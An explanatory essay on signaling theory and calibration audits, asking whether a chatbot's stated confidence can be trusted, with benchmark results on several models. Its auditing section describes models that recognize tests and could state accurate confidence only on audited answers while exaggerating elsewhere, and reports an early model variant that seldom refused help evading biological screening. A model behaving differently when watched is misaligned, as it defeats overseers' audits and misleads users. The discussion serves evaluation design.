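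The proposal met heavy criticism, partly because it didn't explain how a cost by itself could keep a signal reliable. Penn and Számadó report in *The Handicap Principle* (2019) that Zahavi put forward a second idea in 1977, that males adjust their displays to their condition because a display of a given size costs a weak male more than a strong one. This is close to Spence's assumption about education.

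*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) turned the idea into a mathematical model that persuaded many biologists. Each male has a quality that females can't see and chooses how much to advertise, and females estimate his quality from the advertising. In one example, quality is the male's chance of survival, $q$, and advertising at level $a$ reduces that chance to $q^a$. Going from level 1 to level 2 cuts a strong male's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of a fifth, and a weak male's from 0.3 to 0.09, a loss of more than two-thirds. Stronger males therefore advertise more, and females can work out each male's quality exactly.

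Grafen also argued the converse, that a stable signal of this kind must be honest and costly, and must cost worse signalers more at the margin. He restricted this claim to what he called persuasive signals, where the sender would like the receiver to overestimate the sender. Worker bees with the same parents, by contrast, have no conflict of interest, so they can tell each other the temperature of the hive without waste.

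### Honesty without the expense

Later work kept the difference in costs and rejected the claim that honest signalers have to pay. Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, studied the smallest possible signaling game, with two kinds of sender, two signals and two responses. If $V$ is what a sender gains from the better response, and the signal that brings it costs $C_H$ to a high-quality sender and $C_L$ to a low-quality one, honest signaling is stable when:

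$$C_L > V > C_H$$

The "I'm sure" example fits this condition. With a penalty of 5, the claim costs the weaker source 2.5 on average and the better source 0.5, and trust is worth 1. But the condition puts no lower limit on $C_H$, which could be zero or negative. Hurd imagines a bird that catches insects in flight and flies better with a long tail. If strong males can grow one at almost no cost and weak males need the resources for something else, a long tail is an honest signal that benefits its owner even if no female looks at it.

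Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, illustrate this point with an extreme case in which signaling any quality up to one's own is free and signaling a higher one is fatal. Everyone then signals honestly, and nobody incurs a cost. They also show that signals can be almost free under less extreme conditions if the cost rises steeply just above the honest level. Completely free signals can also be honest among relatives, who share some interests. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that these signals leave everyone better off than the costly signals in earlier versions of the same game.

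Számadó and colleagues generalized these results by deriving every cost function that keeps a signal honest in a broad class of games. They found that the stability of honesty depends on how the sender's payoff changes when it departs from the honest signal, not on the cost of the honest signal itself. Penn and Számadó conclude that the costs to honest signalers are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty, and that a difference in benefits can keep signals honest just as a difference in costs can. A source that gained less from being trusted on a bad answer than on a good one could be honest even if both claims cost it the same.

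Defenders of the handicap view reasonably reply that many signals only look free. A threat display takes little energy, but the opponent may stand its ground or attack, and Grafen argues that the average cost of the display should include this risk. He applies the argument to a model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, in which animals announce that they are strong or weak using signals that cost nothing to make. A weak animal that announces strength may have to fight a strong one, so the announcement costs it more than it would cost a strong animal. If we count costs this way, Enquist's signals also fit Grafen's rule.

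The steep cost functions may also be rare in nature. Hurd himself doubted that cost-free signals would occur where qualities and signals vary continuously. Lachmann and colleagues accept that begging is probably costly for chicks, because noise attracts predators whether or not the chick is hungry, and that a peacock's tail is almost inevitably costly too.

Part of this dispute is about how to classify a cost. Grafen counts the risk of attack as a cost of the signal, and his critics count it as a cost of cheating. The disagreement about waste is more substantial, and the critics have the better case where uncertainty statements are concerned. A developer who wants "I'm sure" to be believable has to make false claims costly, and gains nothing by making true ones costly too.

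Even so, saying "I'm sure" usually has a cost for an honest source, because honest sources make mistakes. A listener who sees only that an answer was wrong can't tell an honest mistake from a bluff, and punishes both. Lachmann and colleagues describe a similar effect among animals that sometimes misread each other's signals, where honest animals get punished by mistake and the average cost of honesty goes up. With a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer, a source that is right 90% of the time loses 0.5 per claim on average, while one that is right 99.9% of the time loses 0.005.

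### Why the words themselves can't carry the price

Spoken and written claims pose a problem for theories of costly signals because all words take about the same effort to produce. Lachmann and colleagues imagine someone asking a relative for food in a six-word language: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". To stop people from asking for two goats when they need one, the word "two" would have to be costly, but then it would be too costly to use when asking for apples. A cost on a word applies in every sentence that contains the word, so the cost has to attach to the whole statement.

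Likewise, a penalty for writing "90%" would fall equally on easy questions, where the number is accurate, and hard ones, where it is inflated. Only someone who compares the statements with the outcomes can penalize just the inflated ones.

Male house sparrows have a system like this. Their black bibs indicate how well they fight. A large bib takes little energy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds that fight worse than their bibs indicate. Lachmann and colleagues explain the difference between sparrows and peacocks by what the receiver can check. A sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, while a peahen won't learn about a male's genes until she has raised his young, if then. They expect cheap signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and costly ones elsewhere. Among people, costly signals should appear in one-off encounters, for claims nobody can check,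 and where the gain from a successful lie outweighs the punishment.

Some conversations with chatbots resemble the sparrow's situation. For example, a programmer who runs the suggested code finds out within seconds whether it works. But someone who asks about the side effects of a drug or the history of a village may never find out whether the answer was right, so the threat of later punishment is a weak deterrent.

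Listeners also punish overstatement more than understatement. In another example from Lachmann and colleagues, a dealer sells a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was told 30 may sue or warn others, but a buyer who was told 10 has no complaint, although both figures are equally far off. Customers who react this way push a chatbot company towards understatement. If the penalty for a wrong "I'm sure" is above 10, even the source that is right 90% of the time stops saying it, and readers lose a helpful statement.

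### When exaggeration is expensive but possible

Many penalties are too small to stop exaggeration altogether. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to the Crawford–Sobel model. The cost might come from an occasional audit, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying, and it rises at an increasing rate as the claim moves away from the truth. Almost every sender still exaggerates, but the reader learns much more than when lying has no cost.

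To see why, suppose the sender has a preference gap $b$, as before, and also loses $k$ times the square of its exaggeration. If all senders add the same amount $d$ to their true number and the reader subtracts it, a sender who raises its report slightly gains at a rate of $2b$ from the reader's higher estimate and loses at a rate of $2kd$ from the bigger lie. The two balance when:

$$d = \frac{b}{k}$$

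With a gap of 0.12 and $k$ equal to 4, the exaggeration is 3 percentage points. A source whose answer has a 60% chance of being right writes "63%", and a reader who understands the situation reads it as 60%. When talk was free, a gap of this size left room for only two messages. Now the reader can recover the exact chance for every answer up to about 95%. Above that, the scale runs out of room for exaggeration and every source writes "100%". (At the very bottom of the scale, the exaggeration starts at zero and quickly grows to 3 points.)

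A source that truthfully wrote "60%" would do worse, because readers would subtract the usual 3 points and treat the answer as 57% likely. All sources therefore exaggerate and take the penalty for it, even though informed readers aren't fooled. Kartik compares this to the wasted education in Spence's model. He gives the example of stock analysts whose employers do business with the companies they rate. Their recommendations tend to be too favorable, but if their pay depends more on accuracy, $k$ rises and they exaggerate less. As $k$ approaches zero, more and more sources cluster at the top of the scale.

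Kartik's model takes the cost of lying as given. In practice, a false "63%" is harder to penalize than a false "I'm sure", because a wrong answer is compatible with any stated probability below 100%.

### What a confident speaker puts at risk

People who express confidence face something like the penalty $c$. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues reported two experiments on how people judge testimony. A mistake hurt a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more believable.

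Vullioud and colleagues, in *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment* (2017), interpret expressed confidence as a kind of commitment. Speakers who sound certain accept that they will lose more if they are wrong, which gives others a reason to believe them. As predicted, their experiments also found that speakers whose advice proved wrong lost less standing when listeners had accepted it for some reason other than the speaker's confidence. This effect could weaken the penalty for chatbots. Users who trust an answer because it comes from a well-known company may barely notice the "90%" attached to it, and so may not blame anyone for that number if the answer is wrong.

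Charles Sanders Peirce held that people who assert something make themselves liable to social or moral penalties if it is false, unless they have a good excuse. Some philosophers make this liability part of the definition of assertion, as Butlin and Viebahn do when they deny that chatbots assert anything.

The sparrow's system is a poor fit for a language model that keeps no memory of a conversation. A sparrow with a misleading bib is itself attacked. A user who discovers that a confident answer was false can scold the chatbot, but this does not affect the next conversation, so there is no penalty if a penalty has to hurt whatever produced the answer.

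In Grafen's model of costly signaling, natural selection sets the rule that links a male's quality to his display. Males that followed worse rules left fewer descendants, so the peacocks alive today inherited the better ones. Training can shape a language model in a similar way. If training lowers the reward for confident mistakes, the finished model can keep avoiding them in conversations where it faces no penalty. Confident mistakes can also be costly for the company that trains and sells the model.

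Either kind of cost can keep a signal honest only if it meets the same condition as the penalty in the example. Suppose a company gains 1 whenever a user trusts an "I'm sure", and only one false claim in twenty leads to a complaint or a lost customer. The loss from each such case then has to be between 40 and 200, instead of between 2 and 10, to separate the same two kinds of answer.

The loss must also be greater for a confident mistake than for a hedged one. If users cancel their subscriptions after any wrong answer, however the chatbot worded it, the company has a good reason to make its answers more accurate. But it has none to make the chatbot say "I'm sure" less often when an answer is doubtful, because hedging wouldn't prevent any cancellations.

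## Penalties for miscalibration and the value of a track record

If a chatbot gives many answers at "70%" confidence and only half turn out to be right, that record shows its "70%" was too high, which a single wrong answer can't show.

Guo and Shmaya (2021) tried this kind of audit on the real-estate website Redfin in *Costly miscalibration*. Redfin labels a property a "hot home" if it has at least a 70% chance of attracting an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer by then. With a sample this large, chance would rarely move the result by more than 2 percentage points. A buyer who followed only 20 hot homes could easily see a result 20 points off by chance, so they would have little reason to suspect the label.

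An audit also needs many statements because two sources can use the same words differently. Guo and Shmaya (2018), in *Costly Miscalibration in Communication*, imagine two referees writing letters about job candidates ranked from 1 to 10. The first describes every candidate in the top five as equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 5. The second describes each candidate as equally likely to hold any rank from 1 down to the candidate's own. Both give a fifth-ranked candidate the same description, which is accurate when the first referee uses it but misleading from the second, who uses it only for candidates ranked exactly fifth. A reader can't tell from a single letter which way the referee is using the description.

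### A penalty on the whole record

In Guo and Shmaya's model, the sender's message is a probability, and the sender pays for the gap between what its messages claim and how often they are right. When a message is about whether an answer is right, a natural version of this penalty is:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_m q_m\,\lvert m - r_m\rvert$$

$q_m$ is the share of answers given with stated probability $m$, and $r_m$ is the share of those answers that are right. The sum is the expected calibration error, with a separate group for each stated probability. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how much the sender loses for each unit of error, mainly through damage to its reputation. Guo and Shmaya cite studies suggesting that this loss varies between firms. For example, small or independent hotels were more likely than branded chains to manipulate their reviews.

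One of their examples has two possible states, which we can treat as a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 hard questions and gets 25 right, and assume for now that it can tell which 25. A user gains 1 by relying on a right answer and loses 1 by relying on a wrong one, so an answer is worth relying on only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right. The developer gains 1 whenever a user relies on an answer, right or wrong.

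If $\lambda$ is zero, the developer loses nothing by exaggerating and would attach the most persuasive message to all 100 answers, so users never rely on the chatbot.

With a positive $\lambda$, the developer can do better by having the chatbot write "50%" on the 25 right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, and "0%" on the other 50. Both statements are accurate, so there is no penalty. Users who see "50%" expect to gain and lose equally often, so they are indifferent about relying on the answer. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the time they rely on it.

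The developer is tempted to write "50%" more often. Suppose it does so on an extra share $\varepsilon$ of all answers, which are necessarily wrong ones. The share of answers with "50%" rises from 1/2 to $1/2 + \varepsilon$, while the share that are both right and have "50%" stays at 1/4. The calibration error is then:

$$\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\left(\tfrac12-\frac{1/4}{1/2+\varepsilon}\right)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

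The developer gains $\rho\varepsilon$ from the extra reliance and loses $\lambda\varepsilon/2$ to the penalty. For example, if the model attaches "50%" to ten more wrong answers, 25 of the 60 answers with that label are right, or about 42%. The gap of about 8 points affects 60% of all answers, so the calibration error is 0.05, half of $\varepsilon = 0.10$. The developer gains nothing overall from overusing "50%" as long as $\rho$ is at most $\lambda/2$. In the best equilibrium for the developer, users therefore rely on "50%" with probability $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is below 2, and always rely on it when $\lambda$ is 2 or more.

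| Penalty intensity $\lambda$ | How often users rely on a "50%" answer | Answers relied on, out of 100 | Users' average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 37.5 | 0 |
| 2 or more | Always | 50 | 0 |

A larger penalty benefits the developer because it makes the developer's statements believable, and the developer never incurs it. Guo and Shmaya argue that similar results hold for a sender with only partial information, provided it doesn't claim more than it could know. If the chatbot couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all, the only accurate number it could give would be "25%", and users would never rely on it.

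### Calibrated but unhelpful

The last column of the table is zero throughout. Users who rely on all 50 of the "50%" answers gain 25 and lose 25, so they end up no better off than if they had ignored the chatbot. If the chatbot had written "100%" on the 25 right answers and "0%" on the rest, they would have gained 25. A calibration penalty makes the numbers accurate on average, but the developer can still choose how much to reveal. By contrast, as Kartik's lying costs grow, they push the sender towards revealing everything.

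In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study the same problem with a prosecutor who wants convictions regardless of guilt. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She decides 70 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

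The prosecutor can do this because he has commitment, meaning that the judge sees what kind of investigation he chose and he can't change or hide the result. Chatbot users don't see the developer's training methods or its rule for choosing numbers. Guo and Shmaya show that a large enough miscalibration penalty can substitute for commitment. In the chatbot example, once $\lambda$ reaches 2, the developer does as well as if it had published its rule and committed to following it.

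The problem is worse for a chatbot that people already trust. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender can gain from persuasion only if the receiver wouldn't otherwise do what the sender wants. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80% of everyday questions and users rely on it by default. If it states 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and the developer loses no business, so a calibration penalty gives the developer no reason to point out which 20% are wrong.

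Users could demand more by running the chatbot's answers through software that accepts only those with a stated confidence of at least 95%. If $\lambda$ is a little above 1, the developer's best response is to write "95%" on the 25 right answers and on about one wrong one, which leaves users much better off. The software helps because it never lowers its threshold. A person deciding case by case would be tempted to accept a believable "60%", and the developer would then have no need to offer "95%".

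A less credible sender may also have to provide more useful information. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a firm that decides how much to invest after reading a central bank's report. The firm gains nothing from the report when the bank is fully committed to its announced method, but it can gain when a politician may have influenced the report.

### Exaggeration that survives the penalty

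Guo and Shmaya find that a sender facing a small penalty makes more extreme statements. We can apply their three-state example to 80 chatbot answers, of which 30 are right, 40 are slightly wrong and 10 are badly wrong. A user who relies on a badly wrong answer gets a payoff of −2. The chatbot's message gives a probability for each state, and the developer wants users to rely on as many answers as possible.

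When $\lambda$ is at least 2, the developer's best option is to recommend 60 answers, the 30 right ones and 30 slightly wrong ones. When $\lambda$ is 1.25 or less, it recommends 50: the 30 right ones, 10 slightly wrong ones and all 10 badly wrong ones. This leaves only slightly wrong answers in the other group, which makes the two groups as different as possible. The more they differ, the larger the penalty for moving another answer into the recommended group. In this example the added penalty is $0.8\lambda$ per answer, compared with $0.5\lambda$ when the developer recommends 60. The developer therefore gains credibility by recommending every badly wrong answer. It can do this because the penalty treats both kinds of mistake as equally different from a right answer, which an auditor could change by weighting harmful mistakes more heavily.

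Extreme claims are also easier to check. Guo and Shmaya mention Airbnb, whose "superhosts" must cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. A guest whose superhost cancels, and who hears that the same thing happened to another guest, already has reason to be suspicious. Similarly, two wrong answers given with 99% confidence are much stronger evidence that a chatbot is miscalibrated than two given with 60% confidence.

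The penalty doesn't always make the numbers accurate, though. In another equilibrium with $\lambda$ equal to 1, the developer writes "100%" where it would have written "50%". Users know that these answers are right only half the time, and they rely on every one. For each 100 answers, the developer gains 50 from reliance and loses 25 to the penalty, which leaves it with 25, the same as it gets from the accurate version. As with Model C's inflated numbers, only newcomers would be misled.

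Exaggeration becomes unavoidable in the two-state example if small errors cost almost nothing. The penalty so far has risen in proportion to the gap between claim and truth. Many other measures barely penalize a small gap, including the squared one in the Brier score. With such a measure, the developer would always overuse "50%" a little, users would see that its true meaning had fallen below 50%, and they would stop relying on it. To be believed at 50%, it has to claim more. For one common measure based on logarithms, Guo and Shmaya calculate the claim as:

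$$m = 1-\tfrac12 e^{-1/\lambda}$$

For answers that are right half the time, the chatbot writes "82%" at $\lambda = 1$ and "55%" at $\lambda = 10$. Guo and Shmaya present Redfin's 70% label as a real example of such overshooting, although a poor forecasting algorithm could also produce such a gap.

Even a large penalty allows babbling. The chatbot could write "25%" on all 100 hard questions, which would be accurate but wouldn't help users tell which answers are right. Guo and Shmaya consider this outcome unconvincing when the penalty is large. If the chatbot did write "100%", users who knew how large the developer's penalty for a false claim was would have good reason to believe it.

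### A reputation for honesty and a reputation for knowledge

The model takes $\lambda$ as given, but in practice customers have to impose the loss by taking their business elsewhere. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. It also describes when the adviser gains more by exploiting a good reputation than by keeping it. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 a month, and a single misleading recommendation would bring in 10 and end the trust. An adviser with two years left would lose 24 to gain 10, so it stays honest. With six months left, it would lose only 6, so it would gain by misleading the customer.

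A model that its developer will soon withdraw is like the adviser with six months left. But the developer keeps its name and customers when it replaces the model. Reputation is therefore a better safeguard if users attach it to the company instead of a particular version and can still switch to a competitor.

Experts who want to look knowledgeable, rather than honest, may have reason to misreport what they know. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who has no stake in what the listener does and only wants to seem well informed. Others judge the expert by comparing the report with what turns out to be true. Even with this check, they show that the expert almost never reports completely truthfully when the expert's information can vary continuously.

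Their simplest example is a yes-or-no question. Suppose experts' private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and everyone starts out thinking that "yes" is 80% likely. An expert whose evidence points to "no" should now put the chance of "yes" at about 63%. "Yes" is still more likely to be right, so an expert who wants to look well informed says "yes". Experts whose evidence points to "yes" say it too, so the listener learns nothing. If everyone had started out thinking that "yes" was 60% likely, evidence for "no" would have made "no" the more likely answer, and the expert would have had a reason to report it.

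A chatbot company with the same motive would have its model repeat the popular answer even when the model had found some evidence against it. This would make the model look more accurate, but it would hide evidence that could have changed a user's mind.

Experts who know how good they are have a reason to exaggerate. More capable experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs because they have better evidence. If listeners expect experts to report their beliefs truthfully, a mediocre expert can seem more capable by sounding surer. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found that an expert could credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength. If the same holds for a chatbot, users could learn whether its evidence favors "yes" or "no", but not whether to put the probability at 60% or 95%.

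In Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysis, experts distort their reports because listeners use them to judge ability. A public record can counter this incentive if it scores the stated probabilities. A record that counts only right answers rewards a language model as much for sounding knowledgeable as for being candid, while a Brier score gets worse on average when the model says "95%" instead of an accurate "60%".

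### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A good calibration record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster can earn one without any relevant knowledge. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every day is calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, even if an opponent controls the weather and tries to spoil the record.

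To guarantee calibration against an opponent who controls the weather, the forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. An opponent who could predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that random forecasting can work, treating it as a game against this opponent. If the forecaster knows the opponent's plan, which may itself involve chance, they can calculate the probability of rain each day, round it and announce it. Over a long period, these forecasts will come very close to matching the actual frequencies of rain. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that some random way of forecasting does just as well without knowledge of the plan. This method requires the forecaster to see each day's outcome before making the next forecast.

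Finer checks help only up to a point. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, because those are always wet. But an ignorant forecaster who prepares for such checks can pass them too, even if there are infinitely many. Foster and Vohra report a general result by Alvaro Sandroni that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that reaches a verdict after a limited number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

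In *Calibration and Expert Testing*, a survey of this research, Olszewski (2015) notes that the ignorant forecaster needs to know the test to pass it. But keeping the test secret offers little protection, according to Foster and Vohra, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

Their survey describes several ways around the problem:

- **Limited computing power.** Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody is thought to be able to do efficiently.
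- **Assumptions about the data.** A test can work if the auditor knows something in advance about the patterns that could occur, and rejects any forecaster who predicts something else.
- **Comparison with rivals.** If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify which. If neither does, both may still pass.

A scoring rule such as the Brier score is also useful for comparing forecasters. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says "50%" every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says "10%" before each dry day and "90%" before each wet one isn't calibrated, but has a much better score of 0.01. The score alone isn't enough to judge a single forecaster, because the best possible score depends on how predictable the outcomes are. A Brier score of 0.15 may be excellent on obscure history questions and poor on simple arithmetic.

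A chatbot audit avoids most of these difficulties if the auditor chooses the questions at random, already has the answers and gives the chatbot no feedback. A chatbot that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones may be as well calibrated as Model A, but its AUROC will also be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUROC on new questions is evidence that the chatbot's stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't contradict Sandroni's result, which covers only tests that an honest chatbot would pass even if all the questions were equally uncertain to it. On this test, such a chatbot would also score about 0.5.

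Users may not need to know whether a forecaster is truly informed. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that research on tests for this doesn't specify how anyone benefits from the result. A user mainly wants to know whether acting on the stated confidence levels leads to better decisions than ignoring them. An auditor can measure that by applying a rule such as "look up any answer with confidence below 80%" to a large set of answers.

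### Auditing a model that stays the same

Language models are in some respects much easier to audit than human experts. A company usually gives many users the same model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds), so one audit is relevant to all of them. The auditor can ask the model thousands of questions, far more than any one user could check, and can repeat a question in different words. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, questions asked in earlier conversations don't affect its answers in later ones.

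Fixed weights can also serve as a commitment, but only if users can see how the model states its confidence, which a published audit would show. The audit would penalize the company only if a poor result lost it customers or money.

The model may not stay the same for long, however. OpenAI announced its new flagship in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on November 17, 2026, less than eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A calibration audit of the older model would provide little evidence about the newer one unless the company had a history of keeping calibration consistent between versions.

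A model's configuration can even change during an audit. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of how the model handled requests related to biological misuse. SecureBio got access on October 26, received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report a week later. In one test, an early variant without some of the product's safeguards rarely refused to help evade biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants used the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an auditor has to record the whole configuration, not just the model's name. The tests didn't cover stated confidence, but a change in instructions could also alter how confident a model says it is.

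Audit results can also mislead when users' questions differ from the auditor's. Suppose a model writes "80%" on both easy and hard questions, but is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. If two-thirds of the audit questions are easy, it appears perfectly calibrated. People who answer the easy questions themselves and ask the model only the hard ones will find that its "80%" answers are right only 60% of the time. Separate results for each subject and level of difficulty would reveal this, but each group needs enough questions. With 100 answers at "80%", chance alone can move the observed accuracy by about 8 points in either direction.

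The most serious problem is a model that can recognize a test. Auditing a random one in a hundred answers can be enough if the penalty is a hundred times larger and the model can't tell which questions are audited. A model that can tell could report its confidence accurately on the audited answers and exaggerate it on the others, where $\lambda$ is effectively zero. The same pattern could arise without any intention to deceive, if training rewarded accurate confidence numbers on exam-style questions and user approval everywhere else.

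Recent models show signs of recognizing tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, drawing on OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The issue had already affected how people interpreted tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement reported that the model never went beyond its authorized target in a test where an earlier model had done so 48% of the time. Six days later, the company updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on test recognition. The news outlet Transformer quoted the testing organization Apollo as saying that, for the same reason, the low rates of misbehavior in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

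These findings concern misbehavior and don't show that models state different levels of confidence when they recognize a test, but an auditor who relies only on exam-style questions can't rule that out. It is safer to save a random sample of ordinary conversations, with users' permission, and score the confidence numbers in them once the outcomes are known. This works only for answers that someone eventually checks.

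## Does stated confidence predict correctness?

Researchers have mostly studied stated confidence with exam-style questions. They ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions, have it rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and mark the answers against a key. They generally test models as developers released them, with no extra training in how to report confidence.

In 2022, groups led by Stephanie Lin and Saurav Kadavath showed that models could express calibrated confidence if prompted suitably, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that Kadavath's P(True) measure asks a model to judge its own answer and uses the probability of the token "true", which a user never sees, rather than a stated confidence. In 2023, groups led by Katherine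 Tian and Miao Xiong found that asking models for a probability produced meaningful estimates. Xiong's group also found that the numbers were often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

Newer models do better by several measures, but how much better depends on the questions and on how researchers ask them.

### Overconfidence on very hard questions

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Models state their confidence with each answer, so the exam tests stated confidence directly. Scale reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. At release, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points.

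By May 2026 both figures had improved. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists these results from Scale:

| Model | Developer | Right answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google DeepMind | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | 24.4% | 67 |
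| GLM 4.5 | Z.ai | 8.3% | 79 |

Much of this improvement could have happened without any gain in self-knowledge. If a model writes "95%" on every question, its calibration error is 90 points when it gets 5% right and 45 points when it gets 50% right. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. One entry on Scale's leaderboard got 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy and an error of 51 points. A model with that accuracy would get the same errors by writing "67%" or "97%" on every question.

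The way Scale chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. It accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions. It gets 200 wrong, and on an exam made up of those 200, it would have 80% confidence and no right answers. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a correct answer given with justified 95% confidence is then marked wrong. Scale has removed errors that outside experts reported, and the Center for AI Safety maintains a version with continuing corrections.

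### How calibration varies with the question

Stated confidence seems to predict correctness better on questions that models can often answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: physical scenarios, exact arithmetic, specific words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was correct, where 25% meant a random guess among the four options.

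Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Nearly all of its confidence estimates were close to 25% or above 80%.

A volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, about the same as the two best models' scores, but only 70.5% of the volunteer's answers were right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always states 70.5% confidence would score 0.208, so the volunteer halved that score by varying the stated confidence between questions. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 0.143, and its actual score was a little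 over a quarter lower. By this comparison, the volunteer was better at judging which answers to trust, though one person is a very limited human baseline.

The models also erred in different directions. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and words from books, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually wrote "25%" even though they guessed correctly much more often than that. The request may have encouraged this by giving 25% a special meaning. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence the safer mistake in most uses, but it would still lead users to spend time checking correct answers.

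Harder questions don't always make calibration worse. Tao and colleagues compared SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for most models, with NQ-Open, a generally easier set. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stated its confidence as a number, its expected calibration error was 0.56 on SimpleQA and 0.31 on NQ-Open, but its AUROC was similar on both (0.73 and 0.71). GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of SimpleQA right and nearly 60% of NQ-Open, yet its calibration error was slightly lower on SimpleQA (0.29 compared with 0.32).

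Recent models from leading companies differ a lot in how well their stated confidence predicts correctness. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answered questions as agents. In the "clean" version of the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%. A calibrated model would have got about two of them wrong, but Sol got 21 wrong. In the version with buried evidence, Sol stated a confidence between 60% and 89% only five times, and four of those answers were wrong, so its lower numbers may have been useful warnings, though rare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean version and mildly overconfident in the other, and it spread its numbers more widely. The companies' current flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are newer and may behave differently.

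### Separating right answers from wrong ones

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports both discrimination and calibration for the same models, in three sets of results:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 397B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| First set: ECE | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Second set: AUROC | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
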